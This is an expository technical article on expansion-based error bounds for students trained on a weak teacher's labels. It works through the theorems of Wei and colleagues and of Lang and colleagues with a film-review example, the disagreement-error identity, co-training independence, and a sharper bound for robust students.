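# Expansion-based error bounds for students trained on weak labels: their form and tightness

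## Weak labels, student error and expansion

In weak-to-strong generalization, a machine learning model trained on partly wrong labels becomes more accurate than the labels themselves. The labels, called weak labels or pseudolabels, come from a teacher, which can be a small model or a few hand-written rules. The model that learns from them is the student, usually a large network already trained on other data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found the effect across language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models.

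Expansion-based error bounds are theorems that offer a quantitative explanation of how a student can make fewer errors than the teacher that labeled its training data. This needs explaining because training rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher, and a large network has enough capacity to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. The theorems give an upper limit on the student's error under two assumptions: that the examples the teacher gets wrong lie close to many examples it gets right, and that the student treats close examples alike.

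### A thousand reviews of one class

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a crude teacher to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher counts the words "incredible" and "horrible" in each review, labels the review by whichever occurs more often, and abstains if the counts are equal.

Suppose this rule has labelled 1,000 reviews that are all truly positive (the counts are invented for illustration). It labels 800 of them correctly because of the word "incredible", and these are called the good points. It labels the other 200 negative because they are reviews such as "I had a horrible week and this film fixed it", and these are called the bad points. The teacher error α is the fraction of the class made up of bad points, here 0.2.

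Lang and colleagues stress that the teacher is a fixed function of the text, so a review it mislabels always gets the same wrong label. A student could average away the damage if the 200 wrong labels were random, but these errors follow a pattern that the student could learn.

Suppose a student trains on these labels and then answers as follows:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 800 good points | 770 | 30 |
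| 200 bad points | 150 | 50 |

The 50 surviving errors have mass u = 0.05 and the 30 new errors have mass m = 0.03. The student error e, the share of the class on which the student differs from the true label, is their sum, 0.08. This is well below the teacher's error of 0.2, an improvement Lang and colleagues call pseudolabel correction. The disagreement D, the share of the class on which the student differs from the teacher, is 0.18, because the student corrected 150 bad points and got 30 good points wrong.

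Training reduces D because it has only the weak labels to learn from, but the goal is to reduce e. A student that copies the teacher's rule exactly has D = 0 and e = 0.2, while a perfect student has D = 0.2 and e = 0. A student that keeps all 200 of the teacher's errors and adds 200 of its own also has D = 0.2, but its e is 0.4. So when D = 0.2, e can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

The model and the training determine which student results. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that sees only word counts can put all its weight on the two trigger words and reproduce the rule perfectly. They then trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a network that turns a text into a vector reflecting its meaning, and it made fewer errors than the rule on truly negative reviews. Burns and colleagues also saw a tendency towards copying in their experiments. When the student was much larger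 than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the data. But larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller ones did.

The theorems apply to one true class at a time, so they require D within each class, such as the truly positive reviews. Measuring that requires knowing which reviews are truly positive, whereas measuring D over the whole dataset only requires comparing two columns of labels.

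### Neighbourhoods and robust students

The neighbourhood of an example is the set of examples that count as close to it. For text, Lang and colleagues use paraphrases, though their theorems hold for any symmetric notion of closeness. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) give each example a set of allowed transformed copies, such as slightly perturbed or augmented versions of an image, and count two examples as neighbours if their sets overlap. The neighbourhood of a set of examples is the union of its members' neighbourhoods.

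Under the strict definition, a student is robust at an example if it gives the same answer there and at every neighbour. Lang and colleagues also allow a looser definition, in which the student may give a different answer on up to a fixed fraction η of the neighbours. The non-robust mass ρ is the share of examples that fail whichever definition is in use. Wei and colleagues instead check the student's answers on the allowed transformations of each example. This still ensures that two neighbouring examples get the same answer if the student is robust at both, because they have a transformed copy in common.

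Treating neighbours alike only helps if they have the same true label. A paraphrase that turns "not a bad film" into "a bad film" violates this condition. Wei and colleagues write μ for the separation failure, the share of examples whose allowed transformations cross a true class boundary, and expect it to be small. Lang and colleagues don't need this term because they only use neighbours within the same true class.

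A robust student that copies the teacher's error on a bad point will disagree with the teacher on good points. For example, the review about the horrible week has paraphrases, such as "After the week I had, this film was incredible", that the rule labels correctly. A robust student that calls the original review negative must also call these paraphrases negative, which contradicts the teacher's labels.

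Suppose the 200 bad reviews have 500 good reviews among their neighbours. A fully robust student that copies all 200 errors also gets those 500 good reviews wrong, so its D is at least 0.5. A student that gets everything right has D = 0.2, so training that minimises D among robust students will favour the correct student. If the 200 bad reviews instead had only 100 good neighbours, and those had no further neighbours, the student that copies the errors would have D = 0.1, and the same training would favour that student. The bad points must therefore have enough good neighbours for training to favour the correct student.

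Expansion also has to hold for subsets. Suppose 50 of the bad reviews have no neighbours outside their own group. The student can copy those 50 errors without adding to D and correct the other 150, which gives D = 0.15, lower than the perfect student's 0.2. The definitions below therefore require expansion for every set of a certain kind, not only for the bad points as a whole. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on deciding which weak labels to trust, reviews the recent theory in similar terms, saying that students inherit systematic teacher mistakes unless the data geometry explicitly enables correction.

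### Two ways to measure expansion

A set of examples has the expansion property if its neighbourhood is large compared with the set itself. In *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), Balcan, Blum and Yang took this idea from graph theory and used it to study unlabelled data, in place of the much stronger assumption that two views of an example are independent given its label. Wei and colleagues later adapted it to deep networks that learn from pseudolabels, and Lang and colleagues adapted it to weak teachers that may abstain.

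Wei and colleagues measure absolute growth within a class. Write P(V) for the share of one true class that lies in a set V, and N(V) for the neighbourhood of V. The class expands by a factor k, up to size a, if every set V with P(V) ≤ a satisfies

P(N(V)) ≥ min{k · P(V), 1}.

The factor k must exceed 1 for expansion to be a meaningful condition, since every set is contained in its own neighbourhood. Their theorem on pseudolabels requires k to exceed 3. With k = 3, any 50 of the thousand reviews have a neighbourhood of at least 150, including at least 100 reviews outside the original 50. Likewise, the 200 bad points have a neighbourhood of at least 600, which includes at least 400 good points.

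The thousand reviews have to stand here for shares of all the reviews that could occur. Wei and colleagues state that expansion is a property of the population and will generally fail on a training set, where hardly any two examples are near-copies of each other. The size of k also depends on how wide the neighbourhoods are. For data in round Gaussian clouds, Wei and colleagues show that sets of up to half a class grow by a factor of 1.5 at a radius far smaller than the typical distance between two points. Tripling the radius gives a factor of 6 for sets of up to 16% of the class. But wider neighbourhoods also give the student more neighbours to be consistent on and more chances to cross a class boundary.

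Lang and colleagues measure relative expansion between two sets. Take two sets A and B. B expands into A with constant c if every subset U of B that makes up more than a fraction q of B satisfies

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

For example, if U is 30% of B, then its neighbours make up more than c times 30% of A. The condition exempts sets smaller than the threshold q, whereas Wei and colleagues exempt large sets. Lang and colleagues also require expansion only for sets that some student in the chosen model class could produce, as its robust mistakes or its robust correct answers, rather than for every set.

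The constant in this definition cannot be more than 1. When U is all of B, its share of B is 1, and its neighbours' share of A is at most 1.

Relative expansion can go in two directions. Bad-to-good expansion, with constant c_bg, requires subsets of the bad points to have enough neighbours among the good points. It penalizes student errors through the mechanism above, and the theorem of Wei and colleagues relies on this kind of expansion. Good-to-bad expansion, with constant c_gb, requires subsets of the good points to have enough neighbours among the bad points. If the student is right and robust on a good review, it is also right on that review's bad neighbours, whatever labels the teacher gave them. The main correction theorem of Lang and colleagues uses this direction.

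In the example, the 200 bad reviews reach 500 of the 800 good ones, so c_bg is at most 500/800, or 0.625. It may be much lower, because the constant depends on the worst subset, and a sizeable group of bad reviews that reached no good ones would make it zero. If a set of 400 good reviews (half of them) reaches only 50 bad ones (a quarter), then c_gb is at most 0.5.

Both papers write c for their constant, but the values are not comparable. The 200 bad reviews with 500 good neighbours have a ratio of 0.625 on the relative scale. On the absolute scale, the same 200 reviews have a neighbourhood of at least 700, a factor of 3.5. Lang and colleagues convert the bad-to-good constant by multiplying it by (1 − α)/α, which gives the number of good neighbours per bad point, here 2.5. Adding 1 for the bad points themselves gives 3.5. The result depends on α, so a relative constant of 0.6 corresponds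 to growth by a factor of 3.4 when α is 0.2, but only 1.9 when α is 0.4. No such conversion exists for good-to-bad expansion, because a set of good points can grow a great deal within its class without reaching a bad one.

Applied papers also use c in both senses. *COSMOS* (2026), on training models across many devices without pooling their data, takes its definition of c from Wei and colleagues. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025), on outlining cell nuclei in brain images, takes its definition from Lang and colleagues.

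### When a bound is vacuous

A bound can be a correct theorem and still be useless for a given dataset. This can happen in three ways.

The bound can exceed the error of guessing. A coin flip between positive and negative is wrong on half the reviews, so a bound of 0.6 does not show that the student does better than guessing.

An expansion-based bound may be no better than the triangle inequality, e ≤ D + α. This inequality holds for any student and any data, because wherever the student is wrong, either it differs from the teacher or the teacher is wrong too. For the student in the table, it gives 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.38. A theorem that assumes expansion and robustness but gives a bound of 0.38 or more for this student does not improve on the triangle inequality, which needs neither assumption.

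A bound can also fail to fall below α, the teacher's error. A bound of 0.3 would beat both the coin flip and the triangle inequality here, but it would still allow the student's error to exceed the teacher's 0.2, so it does not certify any correction. Falling below α is the most demanding of the three tests, because any bound below α is also below D + α, and it is below one half whenever the teacher does better than a coin flip.

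Before the expansion results, bounds in this area could fail on all three counts. Lang and colleagues applied a 2020 theorem by Fu and colleagues to the two-word rule. If the rule labels every review and makes equally many errors in both classes, the bound is at least 4α(1 − α), which exceeds α whenever α is below 0.75. At α = 0.2, the bound is at least 0.64.

### Certified share and performance gap recovered

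For a bound that does fall below α, the next thing to ask is how far below. The certified share is

(α − bound) / α,

the part of the gap between teacher and truth that the bound guarantees the student has closed. With α = 0.2, a bound of 0.15 certifies 25% of the gap. The student in the table has actually closed 60% of it, since its error is 0.08, so such a bound would be true but loose. A bound at or above α certifies nothing. The certified share is not a quantity from the papers, which compare their bounds with α directly.

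Experimenters report a different number. Burns and colleagues introduced the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

"Weak" is the teacher's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the performance of the student trained on the teacher's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the performance of the same student model trained on true labels. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with true labels.

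The measure is still in use, and its value varies a lot with the training method. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a PGR of 0.23 for methods that two human researchers had tuned on a pair of small open models, and 0.97 after a team of AI agents had worked on the same problem. The gain did not carry over to production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

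PGR is higher than the certified share because it measures progress toward the accuracy of a student trained on true labels, while the certified share measures progress toward perfect accuracy. Suppose the student model from the example would reach 96% accuracy on these reviews with true labels. The teacher has 80% and the weakly trained student 92%, so the PGR is 0.12/0.16, or 0.75, while the student has closed 60% of the gap to perfect accuracy. If the student trained on true labels also reached only 92%, the PGR would be 1, but 40% of the teacher's error would remain. PGR equals (α − e) divided by (α − e*), where e* is the error of the student trained on true labels. A bound of 0.15 on e therefore guarantees a PGR of at least 0.05/0.16, about 0.31, when e* is 0.04. The expansion theorems don't give e*, and measuring it requires the true labels that weak supervision is meant to avoid needing.

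## The error count that every bound starts from

The proofs of Wei and colleagues and of Lang and colleagues look quite different, but both use the same short error count. Neither paper gives it in the form below, which is a reconstruction from their definitions.

### Disagreement, error and surviving errors

With two classes, a student can disagree with its teacher in only two ways. Either it corrects a bad point, or it makes a new error on a good one. The corrections have mass α − u and the new errors have mass m, so the disagreement and the error are

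D = (α − u) + m,

e = u + m.

Subtracting the first line from the second removes m and leaves

e = D − α + 2u.

For the student in the table above, this gives 0.18 − 0.2 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.08, which matches the direct count. The equation holds within each class, and it also holds over all classes together when each quantity is averaged.

The 2 in front of u comes from holding D fixed. If the student goes back to the teacher's wrong answer on one review it had corrected, that adds an error and removes a disagreement. To keep D the same, the student must also get one more good review wrong, which adds a second error.

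Comparing labels gives D, and a small sample of true labels can give an estimate of α. Only u is still unknown, so an upper bound on u gives an upper bound on e.

The equation was published well before anyone used it for weak-to-strong generalization. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell estimated the accuracy of several classifiers without true labels. They wrote the rate at which two classifiers agree as 1 minus the sum of their error rates, plus twice the rate at which both are wrong. If one classifier is the teacher and the other is the student, this is the same equation rearranged.

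Platanios and colleagues also noted that two classifiers give one equation with three unknowns: the two error rates and the joint error rate. Adding classifiers still leaves too few equations, because N classifiers give 2^N − N − 1 equations for 2^N − 1 unknowns. They therefore chose, from the infinitely many solutions, the one in which the errors depended on each other least, and on two real datasets this came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. Expansion theorems make up for the missing equations with an assumption about neighbours, and they give an upper bound on the error instead of an estimate.

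With more than two classes there is a third way to disagree. Suppose the reviews could also be neutral, and the teacher calls a positive review negative while the student calls it neutral. Both are wrong, yet they disagree. If such points have mass w, then D = (α − u) + m + w, and the error becomes

e = D − α + 2u − w ≤ D − α + 2u.

If 10 of the student's 50 surviving errors were of this kind, D would rise to 0.19 and the right-hand side would be 0.09. The true error is 0.08, so the two-class formula would still give a valid upper limit. Both papers allow for this case. Wei and colleagues' proof puts the points where teacher and student give different wrong labels in a separate set. Lang and colleagues show only that the disagreements include all corrections and new errors, which leaves room for other disagreements.

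### The plane of surviving and new errors

Every student corresponds to a point in a plane with u on the horizontal axis and m on the vertical axis. The value of u ranges from 0 to α, because a student can only keep errors that the teacher made, and m ranges from 0 to 1 − α. The perfect student is at the origin, and the student that copies its teacher exactly is at (α, 0).

Students with the same D lie on a line of slope 1, m = u + (D − α), while students with the same error e lie on a line of slope −1, u + m = e. These lines are perpendicular, so the error increases fastest when moving up and to the right along a line of constant D, even though D stays the same.

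The student in the table is at (0.05, 0.03), on the line m = u − 0.02. D and α alone don't determine where on this line the student is. At one end, (0.02, 0), the student would have corrected 180 of the teacher's 200 errors and made no new ones, so e would be 0.02. At the other end, (0.2, 0.18), it would have kept all 200 errors and added 180 of its own, so e would be 0.38.

Setting u to its largest possible value, α, turns D − α + 2u into D + α, the bound given by the triangle inequality. This bound applies when we cannot rule out that the student corrected nothing.

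### What an expansion condition adds

To improve on the triangle inequality, a theorem has to cut off the upper right part of the line. Suppose that every subset of the bad points has good neighbours with at least three times its own mass. For α = 0.2 this corresponds to a bad-to-good constant c_bg of 0.75. If the student is fully robust, all the good neighbours of its surviving errors are new errors, so

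m ≥ 3u.

In the plane, this is a line through the origin with slope 3, and the student must lie on or above it. It is steeper than the lines of constant D, so it crosses each of them at most once. On a line of constant D, the student cannot lie to the right of the crossing, so the error at the crossing is the bound.

A second student, trained on the same 1,000 reviews, has D = 0.26, so its line is m = u + 0.06. The condition requires u + 0.06 ≥ 3u, so u is at most 0.03. The error e is largest when u = 0.03 and m = 0.09, which gives a bound of 0.12, compared with 0.46 from the triangle inequality. A student with exactly 30 surviving and 90 new errors would satisfy all three assumptions (the values of D and α, and m ≥ 3u), so no bound derived from them alone can be lower than 0.12.

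The first student, with D = 0.18, violates the condition m ≥ 3u because it has more surviving errors than new ones. Since D = α + (m − u), D is at least α whenever m is at least u. A measured D below α therefore shows that the student is not fully robust or that the data do not expand this well. The condition also makes D = α = 0.2 very informative, because m and u are then equal, and m ≥ 3u forces both to be zero.

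The published conditions are usually weaker, and they have the general shape

m ≥ s·u − t,

where s is the number of new errors that each additional surviving error forces and t is some slack. The constraint of Wei and colleagues needs slack because the neighbours of a bad point may themselves be bad, and that of Lang and colleagues, which starts from good points the student gets right, can be rearranged into the same shape. Combining the general constraint with the line of constant D gives, for s above 1,

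u ≤ (D − α + t)/(s − 1),

e ≤ D − α + 2(D − α + t)/(s − 1).

A bound of this kind comes from a small linear programme that maximises u + m subject to D and the constraint. If s is 1 or less, the constraint line is no steeper than the lines of constant D, so it cannot cut off their upper ends and only the triangle inequality remains. The same happens when the constraint line crosses the line of constant D to the right of u = α, because the student cannot keep more errors than the teacher made. With m ≥ 3u and α = 0.2, this happens once D reaches 0.6. Wei and colleagues treat the corresponding case separately in their proof and use the triangle inequality there. If the student is not fully robust, the constraint loosens further, by an amount that depends on ρ.

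### An exact case: independent views

D and α determine the error exactly in one idealised setting, which makes that setting a useful benchmark for the bounds. It comes from *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998), where each example has two parts, called views, and either is enough to classify it. For a web page, one view is the text on the page and the other is the text of links to it. A link with the text "my advisor" suggests a faculty member's home page, so a classifier that uses only link text can label pages for one that uses only page text.

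Blum and Mitchell tried this on recognising course home pages among 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. They started with 12 labelled pages and let the two classifiers label further pages for each other. The page-text classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. These are averages over five random splits of a single dataset.

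Their theory assumes that the two views are independent given the true label. Among course home pages, for example, the wording of the links carries no information about the text of the page. The teacher's errors are a fixed function of its own view, but the student uses only the other view, so the wrong labels act like random noise in its training.

It follows that the student's own errors cannot depend on whether the teacher was right. Within a class, it gets the same share e of the good points wrong as of the bad points:

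u = αe and m = (1 − α)e.

Putting these into D = (α − u) + m gives D = α + (1 − 2α)e, and hence

e = (D − α)/(1 − 2α).

Lang and colleagues give this formula as a restatement of the 1998 paper's result, though that paper does not print it. They write "at most" in place of the equals sign, which is necessary when there are more than two classes.

For α = 0.2 and D = 0.26, the error is 0.06/0.6 = 0.10. Out of 1,000 reviews, the student gets 20 of the 200 that the teacher mislabeled wrong and 80 of the 800 that the teacher labeled correctly, a tenth of each. It disagrees with the teacher on the 180 it corrected and the 80 it newly got wrong, 260 in all.

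Under independence, the student lies on the line m = 4u in the plane, because there are four good points for every bad one. A student with D = 0.26 can then be at the following positions.

| Known besides α = 0.2 and D = 0.26 | u | m | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every teacher error corrected | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Views independent | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| m ≥ 3u (largest error allowed) | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
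| Nothing (largest error allowed) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

Independence is also the extreme case of relative expansion. Lang and colleagues count two examples as neighbours if they share the view the student sees. The student cannot tell such neighbours apart, so it is automatically robust. Lang and colleagues prove that, under independence, the expansion constants in both directions equal 1. For bad-to-good expansion at α = 0.2, a constant of 1 means m ≥ 4u, and Blum and Mitchell's student has m = 4u. Since a relative constant cannot exceed 1, no constraint of this type can give a bound below 0.10 for these values of α and D.

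Real teachers and students rarely meet the independence assumption. Even if a teacher read only the headline of each film review and the student read only the body, a sarcastic reviewer could mislead both, because the same person wrote both parts. The student in the first table gets 25% of the bad reviews wrong but under 4% of the good ones, so it is far from independent of its teacher. For this student's D of 0.18, the formula gives an error of about −0.03, which is impossible. Blum and Mitchell argue that independence is somewhat plausible for web pages, because different people write a page and the links to it, but they add that their own theorem gives reason to doubt this. The theorem shows that, under independence, a predictor slightly better than chance and enough unlabelled data suffice to reach any desired accuracy for any kind of classifier that can be learned from randomly corrupted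 labels, and few real problems are that easy.

Even when the assumption holds, the formula becomes unstable as α approaches one half, because D = α + (1 − 2α)e depends less and less on e. For students with errors between 0 and 0.5, D ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 when α = 0.2, but only from 0.45 to 0.50 when α = 0.45. In the second case, misjudging D by one percentage point shifts the calculated error by ten. At α = 0.5, every student disagrees with the teacher half the time, so D cannot be used to estimate e. In the plane, the line m = u(1 − α)/α is then parallel to the lines of constant D, so there is no single crossing that gives the error.

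Mistakes about α matter too. Overestimating the teacher's error here makes the student look better than it is. If the true α is 0.2 and someone enters 0.22, the calculated error for D = 0.26 drops from 0.10 to about 0.07. In the triangle inequality, the same mistake makes the bound looser but leaves it valid.

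## Expansion out of the teacher's mistakes

The condition m ≥ 3u used above is an assumption about good neighbours. Wei and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that small sets grow within their class, whether into good points or bad ones. This section keeps to the ideal case, where their theorem is easiest to follow: the student gives every example the same answer as all its transformed copies (ρ = 0), no transformation crosses a class boundary (μ = 0), and data are unlimited.

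### How much growth the theorem requires

Wei and colleagues assume that ā, the teacher's error in its worst class, is below 1/3 and that every set holding at most a fraction ā of a class has a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. Their bounds use the smaller of the data's growth factor and 1/ā, written here as k.

The expansion factor is capped at 1/ā because a set's neighbourhood cannot be larger than its class. If the teacher mislabels 200 of the 1,000 positive reviews, those 200 can have at most 1,000 reviews in their neighbourhood, a factor of 5. Ten mislabelled reviews might expand by a factor of 40, but the theorem uses one factor for sets of every size, so the largest set limits it. ā also has to be below 1/3, because otherwise the cap would keep k from exceeding 3.

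The Gaussian clouds described earlier meet these requirements at the larger radius, where sets of up to 16% of a class grow by a factor of 6. For a teacher with ā = 0.16, the cap is 6.25, so k is 6 and the theorem applies.

### From surviving errors to new errors

Let V be the set of the student's surviving errors in one class, with mass u. The proof requires a lower bound on m, the mass of the new errors that accompany V.

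V contains only bad points, so it makes up at most ā of the class and the growth assumption applies to it. Its neighbourhood therefore has mass at least ku. Since the bad points have total mass α, good points must make up at least ku − α of that neighbourhood.

A robust student answers neighbours alike, so it gets all of those good points wrong along with V, and they count as new errors. Hence

m ≥ ku − α.

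This is the general constraint m ≥ su − t with s = k and t = α. When new errors m are plotted against surviving errors u, its boundary is a line of slope k that crosses the horizontal axis at u = α/k. Below that value of u, the inequality does not require the student to make any new errors.

Putting the constraint into the formula for disagreement gives

D = α − u + m ≥ α − u + ku − α = (k − 1)u.

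The two α terms cancel, leaving u ≤ D/(k − 1). The identity e = D − α + 2u then gives

e ≤ D − α + 2D/(k − 1) = D(k + 1)/(k − 1) − α.

This is Lemma 4.2 of Wei and colleagues for a fully robust student. It holds for any such student, however it was trained.

If the student with D = 0.26 comes from a class with k = 5, the largest value that α = 0.2 allows, its surviving errors are at most 0.26/4 = 0.065, so its total error is at most 0.26 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.19. This bound is much tighter than the 0.46 given by the triangle inequality, but it guarantees only a small improvement over the teacher's error of 0.2.

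The lemma gives a tighter bound than the triangle inequality when D is below (k − 1)α, and it guarantees that the student has a lower error than the teacher when D is below 2α(k − 1)/(k + 1). For the thousand reviews with k = 5, these limits are 0.8 and about 0.27. If D is 0.4, the lemma bounds the student's error at 0.4, compared with 0.6 from the triangle inequality, but this bound is still twice the teacher's error.

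### From any student to the trained student

The lemma needs a value of D, and Theorem 4.3 gets one from the training objective. Wei and colleagues consider the student that minimises

(k + 1)/(k − 1) · D + 2k/(k − 1) · ρ − α,

with all quantities taken over the whole dataset. The first term penalises disagreement with the teacher and the second penalises inconsistency between an example and its transformed copies. Lemma 4.2 in its full form states that a student's error is at most the value of this expression, so training amounts to minimising an upper limit on the true error.

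Comparing students this way requires no true labels. Running each student on transformed copies gives its ρ. The only term that needs true labels is the teacher's error α, which is the same for every student and so doesn't affect the comparison.

The perfect student disagrees with the teacher on exactly the bad points, so its D is α. In the ideal case its ρ is zero, because no transformation changes a true label. Its value is therefore

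(k + 1)/(k − 1) · α − α = 2α/(k − 1).

The student that minimises the objective has a value no higher than this, and its error is no higher than its value. Therefore

e ≤ 2α/(k − 1),

which is Theorem 4.3 without its term in μ. The proof does not require training to find the perfect student, only that the perfect student is one of the candidates.

The theorem applies to an exact minimiser of an objective that counts errors. Neural networks train on smooth substitutes for such counts, and training may stop before reaching a minimiser. The lemma is safer to use for a network that has already been trained, because it holds for whatever value of D the network has.

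As Lang and colleagues object, anyone who wants the guarantee of Theorem 4.3 has to know the expansion in advance, because k appears in the objective. The choice of k matters little for training, though, because only the ratio of the two weights, 2k/(k + 1), affects which student minimizes the objective. This ratio is 1.5 at k = 3, 1.67 at k = 5 and 1.8 at k = 9, and it always stays below 2. Underestimating k is also safe. A class whose small sets grow sixfold also satisfies the assumption with k = 5, so training with k = 5 gives a valid but weaker guarantee. Overestimating k is not safe, because the guarantee then relies on growth that the data do not have.

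### Where the constants come from

The k − 1 in the denominator is the net number of disagreements that each surviving error adds. When the student keeps one of the teacher's errors instead of correcting it, this removes one disagreement. But under the constraint m ≥ ku − α, that error also adds k new errors, each of which is a disagreement. The 2 in the numerator comes from the identity, which makes surviving and new errors equal at D = α, so the worst case has α/(k − 1) of each.

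The factor 2/(k − 1) is the share of the teacher's error that the theorem allows to remain:

| Growth factor k | Share of α that may remain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0.1 |

The derivation works for any k above 1. At k = 2 the theorem would still be true, but it would allow the student twice as many errors as the teacher. Requiring k to exceed 3 makes the result useful. Wei and colleagues attribute this requirement to learning from labels whose mistakes can be the worst possible ones for the student.

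*Enhancing Counterfactual Classification via Self-Training* (2021) applies Theorem 4.3 to predicting outcomes under different possible actions, and assumes growth above 5. This guarantees that the student's error is at most half the teacher's, plus the term in μ. The allowed transformations change an example's features but not its action.

### The best the theorem can do

For fixed k, the bound is proportional to the teacher's error α. With k = 5, the bound is 0.10 when α is 0.2 and 0.05 when α is 0.1. A better teacher also raises the cap on k, so the bound falls faster if the data expand enough to use the higher cap.

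Suppose the teacher has the same error α in every class and the growth factor sits at its cap, k = 1/α. The theorem then gives

e ≤ 2α/(1/α − 1) = 2α²/(1 − α).

This formula follows directly from Wei and colleagues' definition of k, though they do not write it out. It is the smallest bound that Theorem 4.3 can give for a teacher with error α.

| Teacher error α | Largest usable k | Best bound on e | Share of α that may remain |
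|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.257 | 0.86 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.333 | 1 |

For small α the bound is roughly 2α², so halving the teacher's error cuts the bound to about a quarter. At α = 1/3 the bound no longer guarantees any improvement over the teacher. In a two-class problem, a teacher that is wrong on 30% of each class is far better than a coin flip, but at best the theorem guarantees that the student's error is a seventh lower than the teacher's.

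The quadratic rate requires strong expansion in the data. With α = 0.1 and k = 10, the neighbourhood of the 100 bad reviews must contain all 1,000 reviews, and the neighbourhood of every group of ten bad reviews must contain at least 100. Improving the teacher does not make neighbourhoods any larger. If the expansion factor stays at 5, reducing α from 0.2 to 0.1 only halves the bound. The Gaussian example comes close to the quadratic case, since k = 6 at α = 0.16 gives a bound of 0.064 and the cap would give 0.061. But this is for a single value of α, and to stay this close with half the teacher error, sets would need to grow twelvefold.

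Unequal error rates across classes worsen the guarantee, because the class with the highest error rate limits k for all of them. Suppose the teacher gets 30% of positive reviews wrong and 10% of negative ones, with equally many reviews of each kind. The average error is 0.2, as before, but k can now be at most 3.33, and the best bound rises from 0.10 to 0.171. The proof treats each class separately, so each can have its own growth factor. At the separate caps, the class bounds are 0.257 and 0.022, which average 0.140. This is still worse than 0.10 because the formula rises more steeply as α grows, so the bound increases more on the worse class than it decreases on the better one.

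### A robust student does better than the theorem

One step of the proof is looser than necessary because it subtracts all the bad points when counting the good neighbours of V, as if every bad point could be a neighbour of a surviving error.

When α = 0.2, k = 5 and D = 0.2, the bound is 0.10, and the worst case in the proof is a student with 50 surviving and 50 new errors. The neighbourhood of the 50 surviving errors contains at least 250 reviews, and the proof allows these to be the 200 bad reviews plus 50 good ones. But a fully robust student is wrong on every neighbour of a surviving error, so if all 200 bad reviews were in that neighbourhood, it would have 200 surviving errors instead of 50.

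So every bad point in the neighbourhood of V is itself a surviving error and already belongs to V. Bad points therefore fill at most u of the neighbourhood, not α, and

m ≥ ku − u = (k − 1)u.

In the example, the 50 surviving errors force at least 200 new ones. The student's disagreement would then be at least 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35, which contradicts D = 0.2.

With this constraint, D is at least α + (k − 2)u. For k above 2, the identity gives

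e ≤ (D − α) · k/(k − 2).

When D = α, the right-hand side is zero. So if k is above 2 and a fully robust student disagrees with its teacher no more than a perfect student would, the student is perfect, whatever the teacher's error. Wei and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their definitions alone. The next table compares the bounds for α = 0.2 and k = 5.

| D | Triangle inequality | Lemma 4.2 | Sharper count |
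|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.145 | 0.05 |
| 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The value of 0.10 at D = 0.26 is the error that a student with an independent view would have. The two match because k = 1/α at the cap, so k/(k − 2) becomes 1/(1 − 2α) and the sharper bound becomes (D − α)/(1 − 2α), the formula for independent views.

The published proof misses this because it considers the data before the student. It first shows that every large enough subset of the bad points has enough good neighbours. Subtracting α is justified for some of those subsets, because most of their neighbours outside the subset are bad. But no robust student could be wrong on exactly such a subset, and the proof doesn't use this fact when it later brings in the student.

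Wei and colleagues give a different reason for the α in their bound. Their theorem on learning without any labels has no such term, and they attribute the difference to weaker assumptions. Theorem 4.3 needs expansion only for sets up to ā, while the other theorem needs it for sets up to half a class, and Lemma 4.2 covers students with any amount of inconsistency. This explains the α in the lemma's general form, but for a fully robust student, the α can be removed without assuming any more expansion.

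Repeated training shrinks the bound towards zero. Suppose k = 5 and each student becomes the teacher of the next. The first student's error is at most 0.10, the second's at most 0.05 and the third's at most 0.025. The same argument applies in every round because the assumption already covers smaller sets. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (2021) mentions a similar, refined result, in which iterative training weakens the bound's dependence on the teacher's error.

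### Counting only good neighbours

The subtraction disappears altogether if the assumption counts good neighbours from the start. This is bad-to-good expansion. Let b be the number of good neighbours per bad point that it guarantees,

b = c_bg(1 − α)/α.

With no exemption for small sets, a fully robust student then has m ≥ bu. If b is above 1, the same two steps as before give

e ≤ (D − α)(b + 1)/(b − 1).

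The sharper count above is the special case b = k − 1. At D = α the bound is zero for every b above 1, so here b determines how quickly the guarantee weakens as D rises above α, not how much of the teacher's error remains. Each extra percentage point of disagreement raises the error bound by 1.25 points when b = 9, 2 points when b = 3 and 5 points when b = 1.5. Correction is certain as long as D stays below 2αb/(b + 1), which is 0.3 for α = 0.2 and b = 3.

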